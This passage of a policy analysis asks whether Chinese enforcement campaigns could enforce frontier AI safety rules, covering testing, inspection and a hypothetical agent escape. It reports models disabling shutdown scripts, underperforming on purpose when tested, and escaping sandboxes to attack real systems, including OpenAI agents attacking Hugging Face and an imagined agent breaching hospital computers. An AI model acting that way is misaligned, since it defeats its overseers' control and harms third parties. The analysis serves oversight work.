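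State attorneys general have an even more obvious political interest, because most of them, including California's, are elected. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) has a headline that could serve as a campaign slogan. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* had earlier promoted his own case against the company and its chief executive. But California's Bonta is a Democrat and Florida's Uthmeier is a Republican, so partisanship cannot explain why both sued.

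OpenAI objects that California singled it out, but court procedure does little to control whom a state chooses to sue. A judge can decide whether OpenAI broke the law and will rarely ask why the state did not sue another company. The Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. Bonta may have good reasons for this, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but he does not have to prove that he chose the right company first.

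## Could campaigns enforce frontier AI safety rules in China?

Chinese officials have described in detail how frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause a disaster, but they have written very few rules that require developers to prevent one. The shortage of binding rules limits the fines that a campaign could impose. A campaign could still give a voluntary safety standard force similar to that of the non-binding privacy criteria of 2019, which app stores enforced.

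### What there is to enforce

China has no national AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law and on safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The standards will probably cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, but there is no timetable.

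Most of the binding rules concern what the public sees. Companies must file public services with regulators and label AI-generated content. Since July 2026, companies that offer AI companions must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement in 2026 to labeling duties and new rules for particular sectors. The Supreme People's Court's first guidance on AI disputes covers deepfakes, personal information, price discrimination and accidents with self-driving cars, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). None of these rules requires developers to check whether their models could help someone make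 a biological weapon or could break out of a test environment.

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no specific duty that an inspector could check. Other parts of the law require developers, like any other internet company, to protect their networks and keep logs. The law therefore covers part of model security, meaning the protection of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) against theft or tampering.

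The gravest risks appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that a national standards committee, TC260, publishes under the CAC's guidance. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. In the 2024 version, the committee did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also covered the risk that extremists would use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing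 concern about the abuse of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). By then, parts of the loss-of-control scenario had already happened. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of isolation to attack real computer systems. The committee also warns of stolen model weights and of AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, which suggests it does not think adequate rules exist yet.

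In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines advise developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials would still need a law or formal rule to fine a company that ignored this advice.

Sixteen companies also announced safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found these substantially similar to the pledges that companies from around the world had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty.

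| Instrument | Legal force | Coverage of loss of control, misuse and model security |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, labeling and companion rules | Binding | Little on any of the three |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | General network security, plus a promise of state supervision of AI |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Official guidance | Loss of control, data poisoning, system vulnerabilities |
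| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Voluntary | All three |
| Company commitments | Voluntary | Similar to the Seoul pledges |
| AI law and life-cycle standards | Planned | Unknown |

### Checking that companies file their models

Campaigns are a good way to enforce the filing duty. Unfiled public services are easy to spot, and although the duty applies to far more companies than those that build frontier models, app stores already do some of the checking. Finding an offender a few months late rarely does much harm.

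However, a filing reveals little about catastrophic risk. Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models answered politically sensitive questions. They interpret the rise in new filings, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, as a sign that the CAC had become confident it could control such content. A company's most dangerous model may also have no filing if only the company's employees use it.

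### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could, for example, guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, or find and exploit software flaws by itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has run such tests, because an untested model works just as well for ordinary customers. Inspectors would need biologists and security researchers as well as AI engineers. SAMR could borrow 200 officers from around the country to look for fake cake shops, but no local bureau has spare staff who can test a model for biological risk.

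China is building some of the necessary skill. The authorities have begun work on a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are very different from the risks posed by pathogens. The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in February 2025, describes itself as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of state support credible. Neither the benchmark nor the association proves that a regulator could test a frontier model for biological risk at short notice.

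Tests are also less reliable when a model recognizes them. If a model performs worse on purpose, as in TC260's examples, a quick inspection could wrongly pass it even if the company is honest. A dishonest company could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells, much as coal plants ran their scrubbers for inspectors. Testers would be more likely to notice either problem if they could return with different tests and read the model's activity logs.

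Campaigns would also miss many models. Suppose eight Chinese developers each release three major models a year, spread evenly. A three-month campaign would coincide with 6 of the 24 releases, and with fewer if companies delayed releases until it ended. A gap in testing is less worrying for a model that has already passed inspection, although new tools can make even an unchanged model more capable.

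If a model's weights are public, outside researchers can test it without the developer's help, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage this. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Such tests reveal problems, but if they happen after release, others may already have copied the model.

### Inspecting security and internal use

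A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Violations during that time are very hard for outsiders to detect, and sometimes the developer misses them too, as California alleges happened with OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack.

An inspector would have to examine what AI agents did, who could access the model weights, and how staff responded to alarms. Experts would need access to company systems throughout the year to do this. A lapse in enforcement between campaigns would be hard to tolerate, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and the company cannot recover the copy.

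Anthropic advocates independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, though developers there may commission outside safety assessments. Even a competent assessor has a reason not to offend the company that chooses and pays them.

The state already watches at least one AI developer closely for reasons other than safety. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some employees have reportedly handed over their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. Officials can evidently supervise a company continuously without a campaign or a formal penalty case. But these measures protect secrets, and officials can carry them out without understanding how the model behaves.

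### Halting a deployment after an incident

Of the tasks involved in enforcing frontier AI safety rules, Chinese regulators are probably best prepared to suspend a service after an incident. They had Didi's app removed from stores within days, and anyone can check whether an app is still available. Suspensions would seldom be needed, so they suit a short burst of action, provided regulators can act at any time. But regulators have to hear about the incident first, and they need the same scarce experts who run capability tests to judge when the service is safe enough to restart.

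An order to app stores would do little to restrict a model whose weights are public. TC260 notes that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. Officials would therefore have to act before release. But a ban on publishing weights would also harm safety in some ways. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

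### The case for a campaign

Only a few companies build China's strongest models. Prabhakar and colleagues mention DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and report that leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026. The CAC could call the heads of all four companies to one meeting, as regulators did with 34 platform companies in 2021, and none could safely ignore an order.

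A central order could also overcome local protection. Provinces compete for AI business, and Liaoning, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. A provincial office may be as reluctant to halt a local AI company as Guiyang's officials were to confront their chilli sauce maker. Regulators might also learn from running a campaign. Singer and Sheehan write that CAC staff gained hands-on experience with AI companies through the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and learned which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

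Yet the small number of companies is also an argument for stationing permanent inspectors at each one, which would be impossible for millions of mobile apps. Five specialists at each of eight frontier developers would take 40 people, a fifth of the number SAMR assigned to the cake investigation. Finding enough people with the right skills would be much harder than paying them, but a campaign would also need people with the same skills.

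The number of frontier developers may grow. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have relied on being able to track a few leading companies. There were only a few because progress came mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of data, and few companies could afford enough chips for it. If other methods become more important, such as giving a model more computing power while it reasons, he expects many more companies to produce frontier models. This has happened only in part in China. The country's frontier developers, about four in number, are still few enough for permanent teams to supervise, but many more companies can now download a strong open model and modify it.

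### How a campaign could make safety worse

Pollution from the coal plants rebounded after the inspectors left, and AI developers have no equivalent of the smokestack monitors that recorded the rebound. Safety tests use staff and computing power that could go into the next model, so managers would have a similar reason to cut back on testing when officials turned their attention elsewhere.

A campaign could also discourage the reports that regulators depend on. Suppose an engineer discovers that an agent got out of a test environment but did no damage. If the company reports this, its apps might be removed from app stores and regulators might inspect the whole industry. If it stays silent, probably nothing will happen. The engineer may prefer silence too, since companies often blamed their engineers in the app privacy campaigns. TC260 recommends a gentler approach, in which companies try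 out new technology under supervision and have room to make and correct mistakes. But companies are unlikely to be open about their mistakes if officials may later make public examples of them.

Officials could reduce this problem by promising lighter treatment for companies that report an incident early. Companies would find the promise more believable from a regulator they dealt with every month than from a temporary team that needed results before a deadline.

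### When leaders would want strict enforcement

Angela Zhang argues in her article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's AI rules look strict but that the government is lenient in practice. She writes that the 2023 measures on generative AI and various local AI laws offer the public little protection. In her view, they serve mainly to signal the government's support for the industry's growth and to help coordinate the organizations that can speed it up. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but that regulators could fall behind the technology, leading to accidents or even disasters.

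The history of the 2023 measures supports her argument. The CAC's first draft required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the CAC issued a softer version three months later. The state also has its own interests in the industry, because government funds invest in AI and state-owned companies have rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models.

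The AI misuse campaigns of 2025 and 2026 affected so many products and accounts that they are harder to call lenient. But they dealt mostly with content, labels and filing, and barely addressed the most serious risks in Framework 3.0. China is lenient on frontier safety mainly because of a lack of binding duties, so enforcing existing rules more strictly would not remove that leniency.

Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and relax it when China seems to be behind or growth is weak.

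| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Platform crackdown, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Looser rules |
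| From early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek-R1 | Fragile | Uncertain, with early signs of tightening |

The account's figures fit an explanation based on technological confidence better than one based on economic growth. Rules were few while the economy grew at a steady 6.5 percent, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent. The account also covers only four periods, so it is more useful for describing past policy than for predicting the next change.

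Chinese AI regulation appears to have tightened moderately since July 2025. The CAC's second AI campaign was larger than the first, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But economic growth is still a high priority. The economy expanded by 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Briefing, and the NDRC, which promised the AI law, is responsible for economic planning. Even TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" in its safety framework. Some of the strongest official warnings concern foreign models. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

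Under both accounts, leaders have reasons to avoid slowing their best AI companies over risks that have not yet caused visible harm in China. A serious accident could change this quickly, and agencies might then overreact, as they do in Zhang's model of the platform crackdown.

### A hypothetical incident and a three-month campaign

In a hypothetical case, a large Chinese developer is testing a new agent on its own network. The agent exploits a software flaw, reaches the internet and breaks into a hospital group's computers, apparently to find data that would help it finish its task. The hospitals cancel operations for two days. The developer learns of the attack from the police. It has already published the weights of a slightly older model with similar abilities. Central leaders order a three-month campaign on the safety of AI agents.

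In the first week, the CAC would probably suspend the developer's public services and summon the heads of its main competitors. Every frontier developer would stop testing agents on machines with internet access, search its logs for similar escapes and send the CAC a report. The immediate risk would fall, perhaps by a lot, but copies of the older model would stay on computers around the world. Provincial offices would have to show results too, and offices with nobody who could read the logs might ask for written promises or suspend harmless agents made by small companies.

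At the end of the campaign, the CAC would publish totals, such as 60 companies inspected, 400 problems corrected and 15 agents withdrawn. These totals would not show whether an agent could still escape. The developer's engineers would have repaired the flaw, separated the test network from the internet and improved the logs, and its services would return after a second test. The CAC might also have drafted a rule requiring companies to report escapes within a day. The experts it had borrowed from universities and laboratories would go back to their jobs.

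A year after the campaign ended, the eight developers would have released 24 more major models if each kept releasing three a year, and the campaign's inspectors would have tested none of them. The separate test network and the better logs would probably still exist, because removing them would take effort. Internet-connected tests would have resumed, since developers need to know how agents perform in realistic conditions. Companies under pressure to release a model might have shortened the safety checks before each test.

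The outcome would depend heavily on what leaders had set up during those three months. If they had given a permanent team access to the developers' systems and protected companies that reported escapes promptly, the team would have examined many of the new models and would have records of minor incidents to learn from. If they had relied on the reporting rule alone, they might well have received no reports. Given how often OpenAI alone lost control of agents, by California's account, a year without a report from eight developers would more likely mean that they had missed or hidden escapes than that none had occurred.
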